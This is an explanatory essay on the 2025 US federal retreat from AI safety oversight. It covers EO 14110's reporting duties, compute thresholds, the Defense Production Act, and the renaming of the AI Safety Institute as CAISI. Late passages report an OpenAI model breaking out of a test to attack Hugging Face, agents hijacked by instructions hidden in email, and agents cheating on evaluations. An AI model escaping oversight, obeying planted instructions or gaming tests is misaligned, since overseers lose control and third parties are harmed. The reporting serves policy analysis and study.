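# The 2025 US federal shift from AI safety oversight to AI dominance

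## What could the federal government know or do about a risky AI model before 2025?

Under President Joe Biden, the federal government began to collect safety information from the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day he took office, 20 January 2025. His administration then renamed the federal AI Safety Institute, published an AI Action Plan with American "dominance" as its goal, and tried to stop states from writing their own AI rules. Critics argue that these steps left the federal government without the legal basis or political will to act when developers themselves report serious risks.

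American law distinguishes a reporting duty, which obliges a company to give the government information, from a power to halt, which lets an official delay, restrict or withdraw a product. Drug law contains both. A manufacturer must submit its trial results, and it may not sell the drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. In late 2024, the federal government had a recent reporting duty for AI models, a small testing institute and some voluntary agreements.

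### An order that needed a statute

An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch. The President can use one to tell a department what to study, what to buy, or how to use powers Congress has already given it, but cannot use one to create a new duty for a private company unless a statute or one of the President's own constitutional powers supports it. The Supreme Court enforced that limit in 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, when it refused to let President Truman keep control of steel mills he had seized during the Korean War. A later president can undo an order simply by signing another. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service paper, identifies Trump's Executive Order 14148 as the one that ended Biden's order.

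Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of its 36 pages in the Federal Register (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023) contain tasks for agencies, such as writing guidelines, assessing risks and hiring staff. Section 4.2, however, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require information from companies. Biden needed a statute for that, so he cited the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law on industry and national defence.

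### Who had to report, and what

The duty applied to any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". Biden's order defined this as a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), works across many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples included making it substantially easier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria was covered even if it had safeguards, such as filters that blocked dangerous answers.

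Nobody can be certain what a model can do before it is trained and tested, so Biden used the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in for capability until the Commerce Department worked out better criteria. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequence data, such as DNA.

A common estimate puts the computing power of a training run at six operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Take a model of 10^12 parameters (a trillion) and a training text of 2 × 10^13 tokens:

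6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

That run exceeded the threshold, so its developer had to report it. With 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, the total would have been 9 × 10^25, and the developer would not have had to report it. The total also depends on how operations are counted. The factor of six treats a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, a convention Commerce later wrote into its proposed rule. A developer who counted the pair as one would have put the first run at 6 × 10^25, well under the threshold.

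Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained anything. This applied to any cluster in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's analysis from November 2023, puts the peak of one Nvidia H100, then a leading chip for training, at 1,979 trillion operations per second. At that rate, a cluster would need about 50,000 chips to reach the threshold. Running at its theoretical peak, it would complete the trillion-parameter example in 14 days, but real training runs take longer because they run well below the peak.

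Model developers had to tell the government about their current and planned training and the physical and digital protections around it. They had to report who owned and held the model weights (the finished parameters, which anyone who steals them can run) and how they protected them. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and any steps they had taken to meet safety objectives. They had to keep all this information up to date. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, on software vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them, on influencing real or virtual events, and on a model's ability to copy itself.

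This left two gaps. In that interim period, the duty covered only tests that a company "has conducted", so a developer that never tested for biological weapons had no such result to report. The duty also depended on the size of the training run, so a developer that found an alarming capability in a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations did not have to tell the government under the interim thresholds.

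To learn about foreign developers who rented American computers, Biden also used a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a President regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. In his message to Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, he tied these provisions to the existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity. Cloud providers were to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Commerce proposed a rule requiring these reports in January 2024. This part of the order did not cover American companies training their own models.

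### The Defense Production Act and the quarrel over it

The order did not specify which part of the DPA it relied on, but lawyers concluded that it was section 705. This section lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, as far as is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress specified that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Before the power is used, a competent authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must be assured that no federal agency already holds adequate data.

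A person who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to matter much to a frontier developer, but the prison term might deter its executives. If a company defies a subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt. When a firm asks for confidential treatment, the Act bars anyone from publishing its information unless the President determines that secrecy would be contrary to the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully leaks the information risks the same fine and prison term. The public therefore did not ordinarily see what companies reported to the government under section 705.

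Biden's authority to use this power on AI developers was disputed from the start. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, a member objected that Congress had "wisely" not authorised the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies, and that the order used emergency powers to do so anyway. Mehra (2025) develops this objection in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. She concedes that section 705 is broadly worded, but argues that the power is meant for administering the Act, and that the Act exists to secure the supply of critical goods. Presidents have used it for strategic minerals, vaccines, ventilators and masks. AI, she argues, is not in short supply, and the order demanded information rather than goods, unlike earlier orders. Mehra adds that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges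 hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in a statute that does not clearly grant it.

Part of this argument relies on the wrong passages. To show that the order targeted "generic societal harms", Mehra quotes its lines on ethical development, content labelling, bias and jobs, which come from the opening statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2, which imposed the duty, refers to national defence and critical infrastructure, and the tests it lists concern biological weapons and software exploits more than fairness.

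In July 2024, the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* called the public arguments against the order "legally dubious". Congress has repeatedly widened the Defense Production Act's definition of national defence, which now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Commerce had already used its survey power under the Act to assess the American AI sector in 1994. Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) points out that the government also regularly uses the Act to get priority for its own orders for software and IT services.

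The Commerce Department also said that makers of military equipment, intelligence sensors and security software were already building AI into their products. It argued that the government therefore had to know which models existed, how reliably they worked, how well their owners guarded them, and what an adversary might do with them.

The objection is stronger against the form of the reporting duty than against its subject. Earlier surveys under section 705 covered an industry at one point in time, whereas Biden asked for reports in peacetime on an "ongoing basis" with no end date. The Institute for Law & AI acknowledged that this was unusual and could raise a problem of executive overreach. It noted that when Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush called peacetime data collection under section 705 an inappropriate intrusion into the lives of business owners. No court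 decided the matter before Trump revoked the order. Yet even Mehra thought that judges would probably defer to a President who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Hardly anyone denied that the government had some power to ask questions, but its extent was disputed.

### The reporting rule that Commerce did not finish

Biden had given the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the department sent a mandatory one-off survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. To make the collection regular, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September.

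Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an answer. After a notification, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that every quarter for seven quarters before it could stop reporting. The questions had to cover the topics in Biden's order, and the bureau added a broad category for any other information on a model's safety and reliability, or on "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". This category would have covered a developer's private concerns about its own model, even if they did not come from a formal red-team test.

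The bureau also adjusted the thresholds, dropping the condition that a cluster sit in a single data centre and raising the required link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It specified that owners should calculate peak performance without sparsity, a shortcut in which a chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Nvidia includes that shortcut in its figure for the H100, so the change roughly doubled the number of H100s a cluster needed to be reportable, to about 100,000. The bureau planned a separate survey for biological models.

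The rule would have affected few firms. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all well-resourced technology companies. It also said the 10^26 threshold lay above "all or virtually all models in use", so the duty would mainly have applied to the next generation of models. The bureau estimated the yearly burden at 5,000 hours for all new respondents combined. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work. Mehra warned that compliance could delay products and weaken American firms against their competitors. That much paperwork could not have done so alone, but she was also concerned about the cost of preparing detailed disclosures about a model's design and vulnerabilities.

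The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted models to withstand cyberattacks and carry a limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or non-state actors. In its notice, it wrote that the answers would help officials decide whether to invest in the defence industry, "counteract the dangerous capabilities identified", or ensure that safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate. The notice included no way to enforce those safeguards. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025. The government still depended on the previous winter's survey for regular information about frontier training.

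### Testing by agreement

Developers' reports covered the tests they chose to run and how they interpreted the results, so officials needed their own testers to check them. In November 2023, days after Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST to develop ways of measuring what advanced models can do and to evaluate models itself. NIST develops standards and measurements but does not license products, and Congress had not given the institute its own mandate in law. The institute could not demand access to a model, and Commerce could rename and redirect it without asking Congress, as it did in June 2025.

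The institute therefore needed developers' consent to get access to their models. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, that provided for access to their major new models before and after public release. The institute would test the models, do joint research with the companies on evaluating and reducing risks, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The two institutes published joint results on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December. This was quick for a government that had employed hardly any such testers a year earlier, but the testing depended on the companies' willingness to cooperate. The agreements did not require the institute's approval before a release.

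Biden formalised the arrangement in National Security Memorandum 25, which he signed on 24 October 2024. Such a memorandum directs agencies in the same way as an executive order. This memorandum made the AISI the government's main contact with private developers for voluntary testing, and told it to try, within 180 days, to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other dangerous models. The National Security Agency was to develop classified tests for cyber threats, and the Department of Energy was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks.

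Under Biden's memorandum, if an agency concluded that someone could use a model to harm public safety significantly, the AISI was to send the developer the finding and any recommendations for reducing the risk. The memorandum made pre-release tests depend on the companies' cooperation and gave no agency the power to issue an order if a company ignored the advice.

### What an official could do with a warning

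Suppose that in December 2024 a developer had told Commerce that its unreleased model gave novices real help in making a biological weapon, and that it planned to release the model the following week. Officials could have asked more questions under section 705. The AISI could have tested the model, with the developer's permission, and recommended a delay. The President could have published the report after determining that secrecy harmed the national defence, which might have shamed the company into waiting. None of them could have used the order, the reporting provision, the proposed rule, the testing agreements or the memorandum to forbid the release. Neither the order nor the proposed rule set a level of danger above which a model had to stay off the market.

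Section 706 of the DPA allows the President to seek an injunction, but only against a violation of the Act. Hiding test results would have been a violation, but a company that reported them in full and then released the model would have met its obligation under section 705, and a judge would have had no grounds under that section for an injunction.

An official who wanted to stop the release of a risky model would have had to use a law that Congress wrote for some other purpose. The Institute for Law & AI surveyed such laws to see whether they could support a comprehensive system for tracking and licensing frontier models. It concluded that they could not, though it found several partial routes, each with a serious drawback.

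Title I of the DPA lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities for the national defence. In theory he could have withheld chips from unsafe developers or ordered them to put other work first. The institute said this would be unprecedentedly aggressive, and no President had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Rozenshtein likewise treats going from Biden's information requests to compulsion under Title I as an enormous escalation.

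The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in some privacy cases it has made companies delete models built on illegally collected data. But deception requires a misleading statement or omission, so the deception case would have been weaker against a developer that openly described the danger. The commission would have had to argue that the release was unfair to consumers, which is an awkward argument to make about a weapons risk. The government could also have written safety conditions into federal contracts, but a developer could have avoided them by declining the money. Section 708 of the DPA offered protection from antitrust suits to companies that voluntarily agreed among themselves, with the President's approval, to pause or slow their training runs.

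Export controls came closest to letting the government stop a risky model immediately. The Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once and without public rulemaking. It sent Nvidia one in August 2022, covering sales of certain chips to China and Russia. The Institute for Law & AI saw no obvious constitutional bar to controlling non-public, proprietary software much like physical goods. However, the rules generally exempt anything a developer has made freely available to the public, and the government had so far aimed its AI controls mainly at hardware. Such a letter could have kept a closed model from customers abroad and from foreign nationals inside the United States, but it would not by itself have barred the developer from offering it to Americans.

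## What did the revocation of Executive Order 14110 end, and which powers survived it?

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. He did so through Executive Order 14148 (Federal Register, 2025), which took effect at once. The AI order is the 59th of 78 entries on its list of revocations, most of which concern other subjects such as climate, immigration and diversity programmes. Trump complained in the opening section about diversity policies, the border and the burden of climate regulation on businesses, but he gave no reason for revoking the AI order in particular.

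Trump also told the White House's Domestic Policy Council and National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders. His national security adviser had 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. National Security Memorandum 25, which gave the AI Safety Institute its role in voluntary testing, was therefore under review, but the January list did not revoke it.

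Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Under its one-sentence policy section, the United States is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for this policy. He told three of them (the assistant for science and technology, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser) to immediately review all regulations, policies and other actions that agencies had taken under Biden's order.

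The advisers were to identify any measure that was, or "may be", inconsistent with the dominance policy or an obstacle to it. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind it where appropriate and lawful, or propose to do so, and grant every available exemption in the meantime. This standard was easy to meet, because reviewers did not have to find that a measure had held back an American company. But national security is one of the policy's stated aims, and the Commerce Department had defended the reporting duty on that ground, so the advisers could have kept the duty's substance without contradicting the policy. Trump left the judgement to them and did not require them to explain it publicly.

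In a December 2025 order on state AI laws, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote that he had revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry" pursuant to Executive Order 14179, which he issued on 23 January. However, an earlier order had already ended Biden's instructions on 20 January. The opening of Executive Order 14179 contains the words "This order revokes", but none of its clauses revokes anything, and section 5 treats Biden's order as already revoked. Executive Order 14179 instead set the test for whatever agencies had built on Biden's instructions.

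### What ended, and what agencies replaced

The reporting duty ended on the first day of Trump's second term. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information but does not require companies to volunteer it, and Biden's order had instructed the government to make that demand. Once Trump revoked the order, a developer that trained a larger model, or found something alarming in one, no longer owed the federal government a report under it. The Commerce Department kept the answers to its January 2024 survey, under the Act's confidentiality rules, but they were a year old.

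The revocation also ended some of the provisions on foreign customers of American cloud providers. Commerce had based its proposed rule on two orders, and Trump did not revoke the older one. He had signed it in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers.

Commerce never finished the proposed rule on quarterly reports, and seems to have left it alone rather than formally withdrawn it. The legal difference is small, because a proposed rule binds nobody. In its Federal Register notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security had cited three sources of authority: the DPA; President Obama's Executive Order 13603 of 2012, which delegated powers under the Act to departments; and Biden's order. The revocation removed only Biden's order. Even so, the bureau could hardly have finalized the rule as proposed, because it had explained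 that Biden's order dictated much of what companies would have to report. To revive the rule, it would probably have to propose it again on a different basis and invite new comments.

The guidance to agencies on their own use of AI survived in revised form. The law firm Akin's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the Office of Management and Budget had issued two memoranda under Biden, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. Trump gave the office 60 days to revise them, and it issued replacements on 3 April 2025, ten days late. The new memoranda put more weight on rapid adoption, but they kept chief AI officers in the agencies and still required testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" uses, with waivers allowed. Congress had required such guidance in statutes of 2020 and 2022, so the office had to keep some version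 of it. No statute required developers to report on frontier models, and the administration did not replace the order's reporting requirement.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Another measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, ended in the spring. Biden's Commerce Department had issued it in its last week under export-control law, so the revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not affect it. The rule set caps on exports of advanced chips to particular countries. It also added an entry to the department's list of controlled items, an Export Control Classification Number, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations.

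Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most companies had to start complying. Some commentary wrongly places the rescission in Trump's first days in office, almost four months earlier. The department said the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to the 2026 Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

Unlike the January orders, this removed a requirement to get the government's permission. A developer covered by the rule would have needed a licence to send its model weights to many foreign destinations. The rule would not have stopped the developer from offering the model to Americans, and it would not have applied to models whose weights were already public.

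The Harvard Law Review essay considers whether such a classification could have given Commerce a stronger legal basis for restricting foreign access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It might have, but the classification covered model weights, and the essay notes that someone who sends a model a prompt and reads the reply never sees the weights.

### Grok 3, four weeks later

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, presented Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, 28 days after the revocation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that the training took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations. This is an outsider's estimate, but it would have to be more than four times too high for Grok 3 to fall below the threshold in Biden's order. Even if xAI had counted each multiply-and-add pair as one operation, the figure would have been 2.3 × 10^26, still over the line.

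Executive Order 14110 would have required xAI to tell the Commerce Department about the training run and how the company protected it, who held the finished weights and how they guarded them, what its red-team tests had found, and any steps it took in response.

It would also have had to report its computing cluster in Memphis, which by then held about 200,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation. Each can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second without the sparsity shortcut. Together they had a theoretical peak of about

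200,000 × 10^15 = 2 × 10^20 operations per second,

or twice the reporting threshold, even by the stricter count in the proposed rule.

When xAI launched Grok 3, it published benchmark scores in mathematics, science and coding, and said it had used ten times the computing power of earlier leading models. It did not publish a system card, a document describing a model's test results, known risks and safeguards. It also released a draft risk-management framework that month, but the draft covered future models and gave no results of dangerous-capability tests on Grok 3.

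The government therefore lost any right under the order to information that xAI kept private, especially about how well it protected the weights, but it did not lose a chance to stop the launch. It would also have had little time to get this information before the launch. Commerce had no quarterly reporting rule in force under Biden, so officials would have had to send xAI a new survey. If they had finished the rule by autumn 2024, xAI would have described its plans in October, while the model was still in training, and sent another notice by 15 January 2025. If the bureau had replied with questions that same day, xAI would have had until 14 February, three days before it presented the model, to answer them, and then another 14 days to complete any incomplete answer.

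Officials might also have learned little from the test results, because the duty covered only tests that xAI had chosen to run. But if the company had skipped a test for biological weapons, the proposed rule's broader questions might have let officials find out before the public did.

### The laws that no executive order could repeal

Both January orders contain a clause under which nothing in them shall "impair or otherwise affect" the authority that the law grants to a department. Presidents put this clause in most of their orders, so it is no sign that Trump wanted to keep AI powers in reserve. It restates a constitutional limit, which is that a President cannot repeal an Act of Congress. These laws therefore remained available:

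| Law | What officials can do with it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Demand information from developers | 11 December 2026, unless Congress renews it |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Protect developers from antitrust suits if they agree, with the President's approval, to slow down together | Never |
| Export Control Reform Act | Require a licence before controlled technology goes to foreign countries or foreign nationals | Never |
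| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency | Never, but the President must renew each emergency every year |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Sue a developer that deceives its customers, for example about safeguards it does not have | Never |
| Procurement law | Attach conditions to the models that agencies buy | Never |

Section 705 is the least secure of these, because most of the DPA expires on a fixed date unless Congress extends it. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, which the law firm Haynes Boone wrote for defence contractors, reports that most of the government's powers under the Act expired on 30 September 2025, amid a debate over how far the Act should reach.

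Congress restored the powers in November after a lapse of about six weeks, but only until 30 January 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that do not expire with the rest, and section 705 is not one of them. The government therefore could not use section 705 to demand a report from an AI developer during the lapse. Biden's reporting duty would have had no statutory basis in that period even if Trump had not revoked the order.

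Congress has continued to renew the Defense Production Act for short periods. In December 2025 it used the annual defence bill to extend the Act to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The next extension came in a stopgap spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to 11 December 2026. *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, from the subcontractors' trade group ASA, also includes the Act among the laws covered.

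Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). At the end of October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) still listed 11 December as the date when government funding and several other authorities would expire.

A longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, is pending in the House of Representatives and would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August.

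Under the House bill, the President could use the Act's power to put government orders first only during a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This would make Title I a little harder to use against an unsafe developer, though the President can declare a national emergency himself. None of the changes in the research service's summary would remove the power to demand information.

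Export-control law has no such deadline, so Commerce could write a new classification for model weights at any time. The Harvard Law Review essay also mentions a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It is disputed how far these powers reach when a foreigner only uses a model over the internet.

The Federal Trade Commission could use its power over deception against a developer that claimed to have run a safety test it had skipped.

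Trump himself used procurement in July 2025, when he ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers can meet the neutrality requirement by releasing certain information about a model, including evaluations, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The government can therefore make test results a condition of sale. Trump used that leverage to address political bias, but a President could also use it to request results on biological weapons, at least from companies that want federal business.

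### A lost power or an unused one

Some describe the revocation as removing the legal basis for federal oversight, and in practice that is close to what happened. Developers' duty to report on frontier models ended in January 2025. A statute still allowed the government to demand such reports, but it imposed no duty until the government made that demand.

Commerce officials were in a poor position to start a new survey of AI developers on their own. Trump had just told agencies to remove anything that might hinder AI dominance, and a new survey would have drawn the same objection as the old one.

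Legally, the revocation is better described as ending one use of a power that still exists. Obama's delegation to the Commerce Department remained in force. So did the department's standing permission to survey important industries, which the Bureau of Industry and Security had planned to use for the AI reports. In its Federal Register notice, the bureau traced that permission to section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) and two older executive orders, and did not cite Biden's. While the DPA was in force, the department could have sent AI developers a one-off survey without a new order from the President. A later President could restore the regular reporting duty by signing an order much like Biden's.

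Trump has been willing to use the DPA. He invoked it for minerals in March 2025 and for energy projects in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that in June 2026 he used the Act's provision on voluntary agreements to help arms makers plan munitions production together. These uses make it hard to argue that the administration gave up the reports because it thought the Act should be used sparingly, though they do not prove that section 705 covers frontier models. Outside the lapse in autumn 2025, the lack of a federal reporting duty looks like a choice.

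A President who wanted to resume continuous reporting would still face Mehra's objections to it, which no court had settled before the revocation. A one-off survey would be legally safer, but it would soon be out of date.

The other difficulty is time. Biden's Commerce Department took 88 days to send its first survey and more than ten months to propose a regular rule. If a new administration moved at the same speed, a developer could train and release a model the size of Grok 3 before it had to answer any questions.

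## What changed when the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation?

The AI Safety Institute kept its name for more than four months after Trump revoked Biden's AI order. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he was turning it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would stay inside NIST. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

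It is hard to tell which standards he meant, since the institute had never been able to limit anyone.

### The old tasks and the new ones

Several of the six tasks Lutnick gave CAISI continued the institute's work. The center was to be the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research, sign voluntary agreements with developers, write guidelines, and coordinate tests with the Pentagon, the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and the intelligence agencies. Biden's October 2024 memorandum had given the institute much the same role.

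He also added work on foreign models. CAISI was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track how widely people adopt foreign systems, and look for back doors and "malign foreign influence" in them.

Its role abroad changed more. Under Biden, the institute had talked to allied governments about shared ground rules for companies that operate internationally, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. Lutnick told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help secure American dominance of international AI standards. CAISI therefore has to measure the dangers of AI models and also argue against foreign rules on them. These tasks can conflict, because a foreign regulator could cite a worrying CAISI test result as a reason for stricter rules.

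Lutnick narrowed the testing to national security risks. CAISI's evaluations were to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In his memorandum, Biden had listed those three subjects too, but he had also told the institute to check whether a model could act maliciously on its own or automate the building of other dangerous models. Lutnick mentioned neither of these checks, nor nuclear weapons, though the last omission matters less because Biden had already given nuclear tests to the Department of Energy.

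### What counts as a demonstrable risk

Some dangerous capabilities are fairly easy to demonstrate. To test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, a tester can give it a program with a known flaw and see whether it writes code that exploits the flaw. A working exploit shows the risk, but a failure is less informative because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools. When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a capability, it usually means that its tests have not shown the danger but are too weak to exclude it.

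Loss of control is even harder to demonstrate. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines it as a situation where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Testers can check in a laboratory for some of the abilities involved, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer or switch off a monitoring program. But they cannot demonstrate the whole event in advance, because it also depends on what the model does outside the test and whether the people in charge notice in time.

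Lutnick's wording gives CAISI little reason to prioritize a developer's warning about such a risk until someone can show the danger in a test. CAISI can still work on the risk, because "focus on" does not mean "only" and "such as" leaves the list open. But the President had instructed the institute in writing to test whether models could act maliciously on their own, while CAISI will do so only if its director chooses to.

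There is a reasonable case for the narrower focus, since a small office cannot test for everything and evidence from a repeatable test is harder to dismiss than a forecast. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, accepts that the country should not base policies solely on speculative fears. But it also argues that waiting for comprehensive evidence would be "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks, because effective safeguards take time to develop. It includes loss of control among the dangers officials should take seriously.

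In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called this a "loss of control" at a hearing the same week. It was the first demonstration of such a loss. By mid-November NIST had published the centre's key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. Lutnick's wording had not changed by then, which suggests that it had never barred the centre from working on the subject, although the guidance came only after the attack.

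### Five developers and no power to halt

CAISI has agreements with more developers than the old institute had. It renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). xAI, which had launched Grok 3 without a system card, agreed to government tests before release.

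Meta had not signed by 24 June, when the White House was publicly pressing it to do so, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

According to slides NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee, such agreements give CAISI access to models before and after release. CAISI shares its results with the developer in confidence so that the developer can improve its safeguards. The developer waives its terms of service so that testers may "jailbreak" the model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards.

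Under the May agreements, developers may also hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This makes the tests more informative, because a filter that blocks questions about pathogens can hide how well the model could answer them, and a thief who stole the weights could remove the filter.

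Like the old institute, CAISI can advise a developer but cannot halt a model. The developer may legally release the model anyway or stop sharing its models with the center.

The testers could also pass a worrying finding to other agencies. CAISI chairs a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members include the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. Lutnick told CAISI to work with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which can impose an export licence requirement by letter. A test result could therefore prompt action by an official with real powers, but that official would need a legal basis outside CAISI's mandate.

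### Published tests of Chinese models, confidential tests of American ones

The AI Safety Institute published results on two American models in 2024, but CAISI's best-known evaluations are of Chinese ones. By March 2026, CAISI had published a report on DeepSeek's models and a separate finding that those models advance Chinese Communist Party narratives. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June.

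CAISI has also compared how easily attackers can hijack AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. For example, an agent might obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email. CAISI built a copy of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It then wrote a program that discovers attacks and improves them through evolutionary search, and measured how much effort it took to break each model. According to NIST, the program found strong attacks against leading models, but the Chinese models were much more vulnerable. NIST also reported that ordinary security benchmarks often overrate a model's defences, because real attackers adapt.

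CAISI does some research on the tests themselves. It showed that AI agents sometimes cheat on standard evaluations, which matters to any official who relies on a developer's test results. It has also drafted guidelines on running automated evaluations, and NIST has published work on the statistics behind them and on monitoring models after release.

In November 2026, the only models named among the evaluations on NIST's news list and the centre's own page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, were Chinese. This is probably partly because Chinese models are easier to access. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, so CAISI can test it and publish the results without asking the developer, while American companies lend their unreleased models on confidential terms. But the institute had published its 2024 results under voluntary agreements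 too, so confidentiality cannot be the whole explanation.

In early November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) went further, reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had started asking in August why its reports on the safety of particular systems had suddenly stopped. The centre's page is consistent with a halt in evaluations, since the assessment of GLM-5.2 was still the latest one in late November. However, the centre did publish guidance in the autumn, when the key practices on incidents appeared.

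### Directors, money and the White House

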